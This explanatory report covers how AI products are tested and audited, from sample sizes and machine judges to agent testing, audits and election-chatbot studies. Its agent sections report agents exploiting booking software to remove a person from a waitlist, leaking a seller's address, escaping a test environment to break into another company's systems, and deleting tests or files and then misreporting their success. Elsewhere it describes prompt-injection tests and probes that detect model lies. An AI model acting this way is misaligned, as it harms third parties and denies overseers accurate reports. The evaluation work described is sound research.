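| 25 | 11% | 113,000 |
| 50 | 5.8% | 58,000 |
| 200 | 1.5% | 15,000 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |

IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one, with more for riskier products. A test of that size is good at finding common faults but much weaker as evidence that a fault is rare. For example, a chatbot that gets one in 50 fee questions wrong still has a 36% chance of answering 50 of them without a mistake.

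A footnote in the Starter Kit, based on a guest article in the pilot's main report, underestimates how many prompts are needed to detect a 0.01% failure rate with 99.99% confidence. It gives a figure of roughly 10,000, but the correct number is about 92,000. With 10,000 prompts, a tester would miss such a fault 37% of the time. A company that relied on the footnote would be much too confident that its product had no rare faults.

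All these figures hold only if the test questions resemble a random sample of what customers ask, and they seldom do. Hostile prompts are harder than ordinary ones, so a chatbot may fail many of them and still serve most customers well. Questions written by the bank's staff may be easier than customers' questions, because staff know the official product names. Repeating the same 100 questions three times shows whether the answers vary, but it does not make up for questions left out of the test.

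### When a machine marks the answers

Few companies can pay people to read tens of thousands of answers. For most applications in the pilot (the main report says 13 in one place and 14 in another), testers used a machine judge, a language model that marks another system's answers. IMDA warns that such judges can be inconsistent, may give longer answers higher marks and may have the same weaknesses as the product they mark.

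Even a fairly good judge can distort the result. Suppose it catches 80% of bad answers and wrongly flags 5% of good ones. If the true failure rate is *p*, the judge will report

0.80*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*) = 0.05 + 0.75*p*

If the reported failure rate is 6%, then the true rate *p* is 0.01 / 0.75, or about 1.3%. Out of 1,000 answers, about 13 are bad, and the judge flags about 11 of them, along with about 49 of the 987 good answers. Most of the reported failures are therefore good answers, and the true failure rate is less than a quarter of the reported one.

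The same judge understates the failure rate of very bad products. If 40% of a chatbot's answers are wrong, the reported rate will be only 35%. It also makes good products look nearly equal to a customer comparing their scores. A chatbot with a true failure rate of 1% gets a reported rate of 5.75%, and one that fails twice as often gets 6.5%.

Testers can correct for these errors only if they know quite precisely how often the judge makes them. If the judge wrongly flags 4% of good answers rather than 5%, a reported failure rate of 6% means a true rate of 2.6%. If it wrongly flags 6%, the product may have no failures. To estimate this false-alarm rate, people have to mark a sample of the same answers. If the judge has flagged five of 100 answers that people marked as good, its long-run false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 11%.

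Which answers people check also matters. For the airport's chatbot, reviewers at Guardrails AI read a sample balanced by topic. For the customer service chatbot, experts reviewed only high-risk answers with low scores, according to the AI Verify Foundation. They could correct scores that the judge had set too low, but they would not see the bad answers that it had passed.

### How scores lose their meaning

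A test score is supposed to predict how a product will do on questions outside the test, but it can't do that if the developer has trained the model on the test questions. If the bank pasted all its fee questions and their answers into the chatbot's instructions, the chatbot would get a perfect score, but the bank would learn nothing about how it would handle the next customer's question. Developers can cause the same problem by accident, because they train models on huge amounts of text from the internet, where many benchmarks are available. Researchers call this *contamination*.

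SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark that tests whether models can fix real software bugs. In February 2026, OpenAI said that it had lost its value, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Models had seen some of the problems in training, which inflated their scores, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions, which lowered them.

Keeping the questions secret reduces the risk of contamination, but outsiders cannot check whether the questions are fair or the answers right. A tester can publish some examples and hold back the rest, or write new questions for each round. Both options cost more than reusing a public benchmark. Repeated testing with the same questions creates a milder form of contamination, because a company that keeps adjusting its chatbot until it passes may improve its answers to those questions and few others.

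Scores can also mislead when a company chooses which ones to publish. Suppose the bank builds ten versions of its chatbot, all of which answer 90% of customers' questions correctly. On a test of 300 questions, some versions will do better than others by luck, and the best of the ten will typically score between 92% and 93%. If the bank publishes only that score, the score is accurate, but customers will still get wrong answers to 10% of their questions.

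*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, let some companies test several private variants of a model and publish only the result they preferred. Meta tested 27 variants before it released its Llama 4 models. The site's operators replied that they invited every developer to submit more models, and that extra submissions by one company did not make the ranking unfair to the others. Even if they are right, a reader who sees only the best of 27 scores will probably expect too much of the model. To interpret a published score, a reader would need to know how many versions the company tested and whether it chose which one to publish before or after seeing the results.

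### Testing what an agent does

An *agent* is an AI system that carries out tasks, such as searching websites, filling in forms or making payments. Its actions may do harm even if every answer it gives is accurate. Chee (2026), in *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents*, describes an agent that was supposed to book a gym class in Australia. It exploited a flaw in the gym's booking software and took another person off the waiting list. Another agent gave a buyer the home address of a Facebook Marketplace seller and arranged a visit without the seller's knowledge.

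A tester who checked only whether the agent had booked the class or found a buyer might have marked both tasks as successes. In October 2026, IMDA therefore launched a second guide, the Starter Kit for Testing Agentic Systems for Safety and Reliability. According to AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026), companies identify the risks, design tests, analyse the results and activity logs, then keep monitoring and retesting the agent. IMDA announced the first accredited testing firms on the same day.

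The tests cover every step the agent takes to reach a result. According to Chee, they check which tools it used, what information it accessed, what decisions it made, whether it stayed within its permissions and whether the safeguards worked. If a bank's agent helps a customer dispute a payment, the log might show that it opened another customer's account before issuing the correct refund.

Long tasks also give an agent more chances to go wrong. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and one mistake ruins the whole task, it will complete a 20-step task only 82% of the time. A company that tested each step separately and saw scores of 99% could easily overestimate how often the agent completes the task.

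Agents also read text written by strangers, such as web pages and emails. An attacker can hide an instruction to forward the user's messages, for example, in this text, and the agent may obey it. The Starter Kit for chatbots already includes a test for this attack, which is known as *indirect prompt injection*. Testers hide an instruction in a document, ask the system to do an ordinary task that requires reading the document, and check whether it follows the user or the attacker.

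The pilot had tried some of these methods on CheckMate, a volunteer-run service in Singapore that uses an agent to check suspicious messages. The testing firm Advai started with public sets of attacks, then wrote 386 of its own, using tricks such as doctored content and scam-like wording. IMDA reports that the tailored attacks were essential for finding weaknesses specific to the service. Advai also knew how the agent passed work from one step to the next, which helped it refine the attacks. An outsider with only black-box access would not have known this.

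Good logs are therefore essential, but an ordinary log may omit important information, such as why an agent opened a file. An agent that recognises a test may also behave better than it would in use. The testing methods are still new. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from the International Network of Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, describes work on shared methods by government institutes from several countries, led by the United Kingdom, Singapore and Japan.

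An agent may harm people who don't use it. The person who lost a place on the gym's waitlist had not chosen the agent and could not have looked up its test results beforehand. They depended on its developer or deployer to test what it might do to people other than its user.

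## Third-party auditors: access, independence and accreditation

A third-party auditor could inspect an AI agent on behalf of people like the one who lost a place in the gym class, but only if the company grants enough access and the auditor is willing to report bad results.

### From engagement to opinion

Suppose the bank hires a firm to audit its chatbot. The bank and the firm first agree on what the firm will examine, which criteria it will apply, what access it will have, what the bank will pay and who will see the report. One criterion might be that the chatbot answers at least 98% of fee questions correctly. If the contract covers only the chatbot on the bank's website, the firm may never test the one in the bank's phone app.

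The terms of an outside audit can be very narrow. In 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, over six days at OpenAI's offices. They could look into only seven questions, agreed in advance, and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report.

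Next, the auditor gathers evidence by testing the product, reading documents and interviewing staff. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) provides working documents for this stage. A chart shows who is responsible for what, from the first idea for a system to monitoring after release. The auditor interviews these people using a prepared list of questions, scores the evidence against a table of good practices, and fills in a report template. The researchers tried the process on two real systems, one that labels business documents and one that helps a public agency allocate housing assistance. They call it "assurance" rather than auditing because it covers how an organisation builds a system as well as the results, and can start before release.

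Finally, the auditor compares the evidence with the criteria and writes an opinion. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends letting companies correct factual errors first, but not influence the conclusions. Companies may also fix faults before the report comes out. The bank's customers benefit if the chatbot improves, but they may not learn from a favourable final report that it failed the first time.

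### What different kinds of access allow

With black-box access, the auditor can send the chatbot thousands of questions and count the wrong answers, which is what customers care about most. But the auditor can't see why an answer was wrong, and has to trust that the bank has given it access to the same chatbot customers use.

Internal access lets the auditor see some or all of the calculations a chatbot makes between the question and the answer. The auditor might also switch off a filter to find out how much the chatbot depends on it. If the chatbot gives reckless investment advice whenever the filter is off, a small change to the filter could expose customers to that advice.

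Company records might also show that the bank ran five tests and gave the auditor only the best result, or that customers had been complaining about wrong fees for months. Test logs and release decisions can help the auditor establish whether the tested version is the one in use. But poorly kept records may be incomplete or wrong, and a dishonest company can leave some out.

Companies have legitimate reasons to limit access, since their systems may contain trade secrets and personal data. Goyal and colleagues point out that even black-box queries can sometimes help an outsider copy a model or extract its training data. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests letting auditors work on company premises or on secured computers, under confidentiality agreements. The testing environment should also stop the company from watching the tests, so it cannot prepare its model for the same questions next time.

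### When more data can replace access

Goyal and colleagues measured how much an auditor gains from deeper access, more data and more computing power. They trained neural networks, called *probes*, to act as auditors, and varied how much access each probe had to the model's internals, how many queries and answers it was given, and how large it was. They knew the right answers, so they could measure how well each probe did.

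The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. The researchers trained 1,650 small models on artificial data and gave the probes between 4 and 100 queries for each estimate. Among the larger probes, more queries reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points. Making the probe larger reduced it by 2 to 10 points, but internal access reduced it by only 1 to 3. The small gain from internal access makes sense because a black-box auditor can already see the outputs used to calculate the gap.

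An auditor with enough applications to submit could compare how hiring software scores older and younger applicants without looking inside the software. But neither submitting more applications nor gaining internal access would show whether the older applicants would have done the job equally well.

The second task was to catch a dishonest developer. When the auditor sent a query, the developer sometimes returned the model's answer to a different query, chosen to make the swap hard to detect. The researchers scored the probes by how likely they were to rate a randomly chosen manipulated answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. On this scale, 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

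Probes with access to only the model's final predictions scored about 0.5, regardless of their size or number of queries. Access to the raw score behind each prediction added 0.08 on average, and access to the model's internal layers added about 0.11 more. The average with full access was therefore roughly 0.69, although this includes probes with very little data. More queries helped the probes with access to the model's internal layers, but only up to about 100 per model.

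This result weakens the first one. Black-box access is enough to measure a fairness gap only if the answers are genuine, and in this experiment the probes could not confirm that they were from the predictions alone. An auditor may have other ways to check, such as posing as an ordinary customer and comparing the answers, much as journalists and consumer groups do.

In the third task, probes had to detect lies by four large language models that were told to deceive in some conversations and tell the truth in others. The probes' average scores were as follows.

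| Access | 100 conversations | 3,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| No internal layers | About 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One internal layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Thirty times as much data nearly made up for the missing access, and for Mistral, one of the four models, it fully made up for it. Access to further layers added almost nothing on average, so an auditor might accept limited internal access in return for more data. Larger probes helped only a little.

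The probes did much worse on kinds of lie that were absent from their training. With full access and the most data, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On lies in which a model changes its answer under pressure, the scores for two models were close to guessing. More training data often made results on new kinds of lie slightly worse, perhaps because the probes fitted the training examples too closely. An auditor who advertises a lie detector with a score of 0.99 should also report its score on kinds of lie absent from its training.

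The models in the first two tasks used only five pieces of information about each case, far fewer than most commercial products use, so the exact numbers will not carry over. The differences between the tasks are more informative. A law that simply guarantees "access" could give auditors internal data they do not need for a fairness audit, but too few queries to do it well. Goyal and colleagues recommend setting access, data and computing power together for each type of audit.

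### Four levels of assurance

"Independently audited" could mean three weeks of queries or several years inside a company. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore proposes four AI Assurance Levels to indicate how much confidence to place in an audit. The paper covers companies whose AI is at most a year behind the best available. Its cost estimates are very rough.

| Level | Time and access | What auditors could detect | What they could miss | Estimated cost |
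|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box queries and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in policies | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2: Moderate | Months; some internal access, records and staff interviews | Carelessness; selective reporting of good results | Sophisticated fraud; problems outside the sample | $1 million or more |
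| 3: High | Several years; full internal access and authority to examine anything | Most concealment, including large secret training runs | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| 4: Very high | Continuous; several separate teams and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including small secret training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

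The proposal recommends level 1 as a minimum for this group and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026, levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible. At level 1, auditors accept most of what the company tells them. In the proposal's example of a level 1 conclusion, auditors found no evidence in three weeks of black-box testing that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. Longer testing or better methods might still find such evidence.

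Several of the proposal's authors work for organisations that assess AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and would have more work if companies adopted the proposal. The estimated costs would be hard to justify for many ordinary products, such as a small lender's chatbot. But any auditor could state how long the work took, what access the company gave and what they accepted without checking.

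### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor with excellent access may still hesitate to report bad results if the company can hire someone else next year. The same problem can arise under New York City's hiring law, where employers hire the auditors who check for bias.

Some of the best evidence on this conflict of interest comes from pollution audits. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants used to choose and pay the firms that audited their emissions. In a field experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and her co-authors instead assigned auditors to some plants at random and paid them from a central fund. Other inspectors checked the auditors' work by repeating some of the measurements, and the auditors later received bonuses for accuracy.

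Under the old system, auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. The new system sharply reduced these false reports, and the plants also polluted less. Because the changes were introduced together, the experiment does not show how much random assignment or central payment would have achieved alone.

AI auditors who depend on their clients for work face a similar temptation, so a similar remedy may help. A regulator could charge banks a fee, choose the auditors itself and have a second firm repeat some of the tests. Three differences would make this harder than in Gujarat.

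First, plants had legal limits on their emissions, but there is no common limit on wrong answers from a chatbot. Second, an inspector can return to the same chimney, but the bank may have changed its chatbot by the time the second auditor arrives, so it would have to preserve the tested version. Third, random assignment requires enough qualified firms, and an expert in hiring software may know little about medical chatbots.

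*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors disclose their financial relationships, and that people wait before moving between auditing firms and AI companies. Standard contract terms would make it harder for companies to shop for a favourable auditor. From level 3 upwards, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit. The paper also calls for an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw a firm's accreditation.

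Kim and colleagues use the term "third-party auditor" for anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. This could include someone at the same company, such as a bank employee from another department.

### The EU's yearly platform audits

The EU's Digital Services Act places extra duties, including independent audits, on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, as Rijo (2026) explains in *Explaining VLOP*. The companies hire and pay the auditors, who check every year whether the service complies with the Act, and the reports are public. ChatGPT was designated a very large online search engine in August 2026, according to Peers (2026) in *Digital Services Act*. Services designated in 2024 had their first audit reports due in 2025, so ChatGPT's first is unlikely to appear before 2027.

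For each obligation, the auditor can give a positive opinion, a positive opinion with comments or a negative one. The comments usually recommend improvements. An auditor who lacks evidence, or who thinks it improper to judge, can decline to reach a conclusion. Most reports also contain an overall opinion.

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first two rounds of audits. KPMG audits some of the platforms, so it is partly reviewing its own industry.

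| Opinion on individual obligations | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

The shares add up to 100%, so they appear to leave out obligations on which auditors reached no conclusion. The overall opinions look much worse, with 19 of the 23 services receiving a negative one in 2025. Snapchat received a positive opinion with comments, and only Stripchat, an adult site, received a fully positive one. Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion because the European Commission, which enforces the Act for the largest services, had so many investigations open.

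A user who ranked the services by these opinions could easily be misled. X received no negative opinions on individual obligations in 2025, yet its overall opinion was negative because of the Commission's investigations. Such investigations had led the auditors of Facebook and Instagram to give no overall opinion. Wikipedia had no negative opinions in 2024 but the highest share of them in 2025. However, its auditor judged whole articles of the law at once, and KPMG applied each verdict to every obligation in the article, so a failure on one point could count several times.

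A positive opinion may also mean less than a user would expect. The Act requires large services to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as threats to fundamental rights or public health. Albert (2025) found in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* that auditors in the first round mostly checked whether the platforms had documented a process for this. The Act sets no clear benchmark for acceptable risk, so the platforms largely set their own standards. A parent could read a favourable report and still not know how often children on the service see harmful content.

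In the first round, only FTI Consulting, which audited X, gave negative opinions on these risk duties. Among other things, it found that X had not properly assessed how its recommendations, content moderation and advertising affected the risks. X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties, arguing that the Commission was still investigating and might interpret the law differently.

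X then hired a different auditor, BDO, for the second round. BDO followed the guidance of an industry group and gave no conclusion on obligations that the Commission was investigating. The group argues that the Commission may have important evidence that the auditor has not seen. But Albert points out that this removes independent scrutiny where it is most needed.

Changing auditors is legal, and some other EU audit rules require periodic changes to protect independence. Only two of the 19 services with two rounds of reports, X and AliExpress, had changed auditors. Still, FTI's negative opinions on X's risk duties disappeared from the second round without any new finding that X had solved the problems. Part of the fall in negative opinions may therefore reflect who the auditors were and what they declined to judge.

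Users can learn some practical things from the audit reports. For example, someone who flags illegal content should receive a timely decision and information on how to challenge it. Services found this obligation the hardest to meet in 2025, and auditors gave negative opinions on it in 43% of the reports. A user who never hears back can learn from such a finding that the service may be breaking the law, which gives them a stronger basis for a complaint.

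These passages are hard to find. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes the documents as legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand. The authors' outlet, Tech Policy Press, built a searchable library of them, with an AI assistant that answers questions and gives page references to the originals. Many auditors also disclose too little about their methods. KPMG found that some reports did not consistently specify how the auditors had tested each obligation.

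If ChatGPT's auditors take the same approach, users may learn whether OpenAI has a process for assessing risks and handles complaints properly, but probably not how often ChatGPT gives wrong medical advice.

### Accrediting the testers

Singapore's AI Tester Accreditation Programme is meant to help companies, such as banks, that want an outside test of their AI but may not know which firms are competent to do it. The AI Verify Foundation announced the programme in May 2026, and the first five firms received accreditation in October: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan.

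The programme covers firms that test generative AI applications. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* page, assessors check a firm's testing methods against guidelines such as IMDA's Starter Kit. They also check its track record and finances, whether it has the staff and systems to do the work, and whether it can deliver the services it advertises. Firms pay no fee and must reapply after 12 months.

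The published criteria do not include independence from clients. A firm could meet all of them and still depend on one large client for most of its income. Accreditation also covers only certain kinds of testing. Ng Cher Pong, IMDA's chief executive, said it does not mean a firm can test every type of AI system, AsiaOne reported. The bank therefore needs to check that a firm's accreditation covers the risks it wants tested.

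The AI Verify Foundation expects end users to have more confidence in products tested by accredited firms, but warns that accreditation does not guarantee a safe product and that an assessment does not cover later changes. The 12-month term applies only to the firm's accreditation and does not mean that a test result is valid for a year.

### Certifying a management system

Companies can also seek certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems. A management system is the set of policies, responsibilities and procedures that an organisation uses to run its work. For the bank, it might specify who approves a new chatbot, how staff record complaints and when they review the risks. Certification does not cover how the chatbot behaves.

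Companies may present the certificate as a broader assurance than it is. Cedars Digital (2026), a Singapore company that sells carbon-accounting software, announced its certification in a press release. A representative of SGS, which issued the certificate, said the certification showed that the company had set up a governance framework in line with international standards. The company's chief operating officer went further, calling it a promise to customers that the AI behind its products "is governed properly, without compromise". Customers can't learn from either statement how often the software gets a carbon figure wrong.

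Still, a well-run bank should notice and correct wrong fees sooner, which is a good reason to have a management system. Kim and colleagues likewise assume that better processes lead to better AI systems, but acknowledge that proving this would require long-term studies across different fields.

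## Testing products without the company's help

Journalists, researchers and consumer groups test AI products without the company's permission, for example by opening a bank account and asking the bank's chatbot about fees. Unlike a commissioned auditor, they choose their own questions and can publish a bad result, but they see only what the product shows them.

### How outsiders collect evidence

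The simplest method is to use the product as a customer would. The tester then sees everything a customer sees, including the warnings and links around an answer, but the work is slow. For *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, a study of election information, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) put 400 questions to Meta's chatbot by hand. They opened new accounts, made their computers appear to be in the right US state, and told the chatbot to forget each question before asking the next. They could not tell whether this instruction cleared its memory completely. A new account also differs from that of a real customer, who may have been chatting for months.

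*Scripted accounts* can show whether a product treats people differently. The tester sets up accounts with different histories or personal details and asks the same questions from each. For *AI and Elections* (2026), the US democracy group States United put voting questions to Google's AI search from a private browser session and from an account with a history of election-sceptic browsing. The sceptic's account got only a list of links every time. But Google was changing its answer format that month, and the private session often got only links too, so the study can't show whether the browsing history made a difference.

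Testers could also send employers invented job applications that differ only in the applicant's age. They would learn how often each age group gets an interview, but not whether software or a recruiter rejected the rest. If employers invite 10% of younger applicants and 8% of older ones, testers need about 3,200 applications from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the gap. Sending these applications to hundreds of employers could reveal age discrimination in the job market. But a single employer would notice thousands of fake applicants, so the warehouse applicant is unlikely to learn much this way about the software that ranked him.

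*Automated queries* are faster. A program sends questions through the developer interface (API), which other companies use to build a model into their own products. De la Fuente and her co-authors tested five of six models this way. Automated queries are cheap and easy to repeat, but the answers may differ from those in the public app.

Testers can also study records of real use, which users may donate. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, analysed 8,600 sessions in which people used AI agents to write software. The sessions came from a public dataset and from agents used at Transluce, the research organisation that ran the study. The agent seriously misrepresented its success in about 2% of sessions and seriously evaded monitoring in about 2%. One agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported that it had converted the tests.

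Records of real use include situations that no tester would think of, but the people who share them may not be typical. If bank customers sent in only the answers that annoyed them, a tester could collect a hundred answers that misstate a fee without learning whether the chatbot gets one answer in ten wrong or one in ten thousand. Volunteers could instead install a browser extension that records every conversation, but it would also record details of their finances.

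### Seven chatbots on voting rules

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google's search engine. The researchers used Google's autocomplete suggestions, word for word, as their questions. By late October they had collected 151,872 answers about candidates, campaigns and voting rules.

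In *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, the nonprofit's founder, Gardner (2026), reported that 13.9% of the answers on voting logistics in an October sample were wrong or outdated. In 5.9% of answers, the mistake could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step.

Error rates varied widely between products. About a third of Claude's answers were wrong or outdated, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. If the sample contained equal numbers of answers from all seven products, the other four averaged about 7%. A voter choosing a chatbot would learn much more from these figures than from the overall average of 14%.

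The reliability of each product's figure depends on how many of the 151,872 answers were in the October sample, and Gardner's announcement does not give that number. If Claude got 10 of 30 answers wrong, its long-run error rate could plausibly be from 19% to 51%. If it got 1,000 of 3,000 wrong, the range would be only about 32% to 35%.

Two other tests in 2026 also asked ChatGPT about voting, and their results look inconsistent at first.

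| Test | Date | What the testers counted | ChatGPT's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| States United | January–February | Factual errors | 0% |
| De la Fuente and colleagues (English) | June | Answers that were not both accurate and complete | 11% |
| Gardner | October | Wrong or outdated answers | About 10% |

Differences in scoring explain part of the gap. States United's researchers checked individual claims, such as a registration deadline, against official sources. They found no errors but stressed that many answers were incomplete. When they asked who was running for governor, ChatGPT left out at least one candidate 89% of the time. Google's AI search also had no errors, partly because a list of links contains no dates to check.

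De la Fuente and colleagues used a stricter standard. They first wrote a full answer to each question, including deadlines and exceptions. A language model then looked for possible faults in the chatbots' answers, and seven analysts assigned the final codes. A correct answer that left out a required step did not get full marks, because a voter who followed it might be turned away. The researchers picked ten states partly because their rules had recently changed or were in dispute, so the results probably overstate the problem nationwide.

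By this standard, 29% of the English answers fell short, and 12% were wrong or outdated. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best, with 89% of answers accurate and complete, followed by Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash with 84%. The other four scored between 61% and 66%, differences that chance could easily explain with only 150 English answers from each. When the researchers asked in Spanish, the average score across all six fell from 71% to 55%, so the English scores are not a reliable guide for Spanish speakers.

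### Did the testers reach the public product?

Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected to the October results. NPR reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026) that part of the test had used Anthropic's developer interface, where the company said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it had found comparable results on the web interface. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers.

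Anthropic's objection is plausible. In early 2024 it announced a trial of a pop-up that would direct users who asked its chatbot about elections to TurboVote, a voting information site, according to Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*. A tester using the developer interface would not see it. The public app may also give the model different instructions or filter its answers, as de la Fuente and her co-authors acknowledge about their own test.

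Results from the developer interface still matter to people who use other companies' products built on it. If a local newspaper builds a voting assistant on Claude through that interface, its readers will not see a pop-up like Anthropic's unless the newspaper adds one. Those readers may learn more from a test of the interface than from a test of Anthropic's own app.

Testers can settle the dispute by putting the same questions to both versions and comparing the error rates, but they need a fairly large sample. If the error rate were 33% through the developer interface and 23% in the public app, a tester would need about 315 answers from each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. "Comparable results" from a few dozen answers would therefore be weak evidence that the safeguards make no difference.

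Even two developer interfaces that offer the same model may give different answers. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) examined companies that run Meta's Llama models for customers. Meta publishes the *weights*, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so the researchers could run the original and compare its answers with those from the companies. A company might store the weights less precisely to save money, or train the model further, without telling its customers.

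The comparison is tricky because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Gao and colleagues therefore collected several answers to each question from both the original and the service, then counted the positions at which two answers had the same piece of text. Let *a* be the average number of matches between two answers from the original, *b* the average between two from the service, and *c* the average between one from each. The distance between the original and the service is then

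*D* = *a* + *b* − 2*c*

If the service runs the original model, all three averages should be about equal and *D* should be close to zero. In an invented example, answers from the same source match at 20 positions on average, and answers from different sources match at 17. *D* is then 20 + 20 − 34 = 6. To check whether chance could explain this, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two groups many times and recalculate *D* each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles produce a distance of 6 or more, the tester concludes that the service differs from the original.

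In simulations with about ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the method typically detected altered models 77% of the time. In the summer of 2024, the researchers applied it to 31 combinations of service and model, at less than $1 each, and found that 11 differed from Meta's original. If all 31 had been faithful, a 5% false-alarm rate would have produced one or two such results. Some services differed more from the original than a completely different model would have.

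Buyers of unofficial access face a similar problem. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined "shadow" services that claim to offer well-known models. The researchers combined Gao and colleagues' method with another that identifies a model from its characteristic answers. On mathematics and science questions, one service's supposed GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini both gave answers that differed statistically from those of OpenAI's official versions. The researchers warn that passing the test does not certify a service, because the test covers only the sampled answers.

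The method would be too sensitive for the dispute over Claude. Different instructions in the public app would probably change the wording of many answers, and the test would detect this even if every voting deadline in them stayed the same. It shows that two versions differ, but not which one is better for voters. Testers can still use it to check whether automated queries reached the intended model, or whether a service has changed since last month.

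### News, money and cheating agents

Some outside tests avoid the problem by using the consumer product from the start. In the EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 news questions, most of them in translation. Journalists rated 2,709 answers on accuracy, sourcing, context, whether the assistant separated fact from opinion, and whether it added its own slant.

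They found a significant problem, though not necessarily a false statement, in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of answers, for example when the cited page did not support the claim. Significant problems with accuracy affected 20%. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, compared with 30% to 37% for the other three. Most of that gap came from sourcing.

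The results depended heavily on the questions. Journalists found significant problems other than sourcing in 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, which was still rising as reports came in, but in only 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. A tester who asked only about settled facts could have published a much more flattering result. The broadcasters also compete with the assistants for readers, and they asked the assistants to use the broadcasters' news where possible, which most users would not do. Even so, the BBC's journalists were willing to report improvement, as the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% in the BBC's earlier study to 37%.

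Consumer organisations can test AI tools on questions where a wrong answer could cost people money. In November 2025 the British organisation Which? published a test of six AI tools on 40 questions about subjects such as personal finance, health and consumer rights. Its experts marked the answers on criteria including accuracy and usefulness. Perplexity came first with 71 marks out of 100, ChatGPT scored 64 and Meta AI came last with 55. In one question, Which? asked how to invest an annual ISA allowance of £25,000, deliberately overstating the £20,000 limit for these tax-free accounts. ChatGPT and Copilot missed the mistake, and a saver who followed their advice could have broken the tax rules.

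*Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026, is closer to a permanent testing service. It covers 17 benchmarks and publishes a report on each model. One benchmark measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up storage space. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

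Gray Swan calculates a model's cheating rate by averaging its rates in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. An agent that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, the same as one that cheated in 4% of runs in every scenario. Somebody who uses an agent mainly to tidy files would want the result for the file-tidying scenario.

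Gray Swan's tracker is most useful to companies choosing a model for their products. A consumer often doesn't know which model an app uses, and the app's instructions and permissions may make cheating more or less likely. Gray Swan also keeps its test questions private, so readers have to trust its judgement about what counts as cheating.

### One grade for a named car

Car safety bodies have gone further in turning outside tests into ratings buyers can use. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US nonprofit that car insurers fund, grades cars as good, acceptable, marginal or poor. In March 2024 it applied these grades to driver assistance systems that steer and control speed while the driver remains responsible for watching the road.

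IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) covers safeguards against inattention and misuse, not how well the systems drive. Engineers covered the camera that watches the driver, looked down and took their hands off the wheel. For hands-free systems, they also held a foam block the size of a phone. A system should start two kinds of alert within 10 seconds, such as a sound and a visual warning. If the driver still does not respond, it should add a third kind of alert or start slowing the car by the 20-second mark, and it must start slowing the car by the 35-second mark.

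Of the first 14 systems, 11 were rated poor, two marginal and only one, Lexus's Teammate, acceptable. When a test driver looked away while holding the foam block, Teammate began alerting the driver after four seconds and slowed the car after 16. Another Lexus system, available on the same car, took no emergency action when the driver ignored its warnings. A buyer who relied on Lexus's reputation, or even on the car's model name, could therefore have ended up with a poor system.

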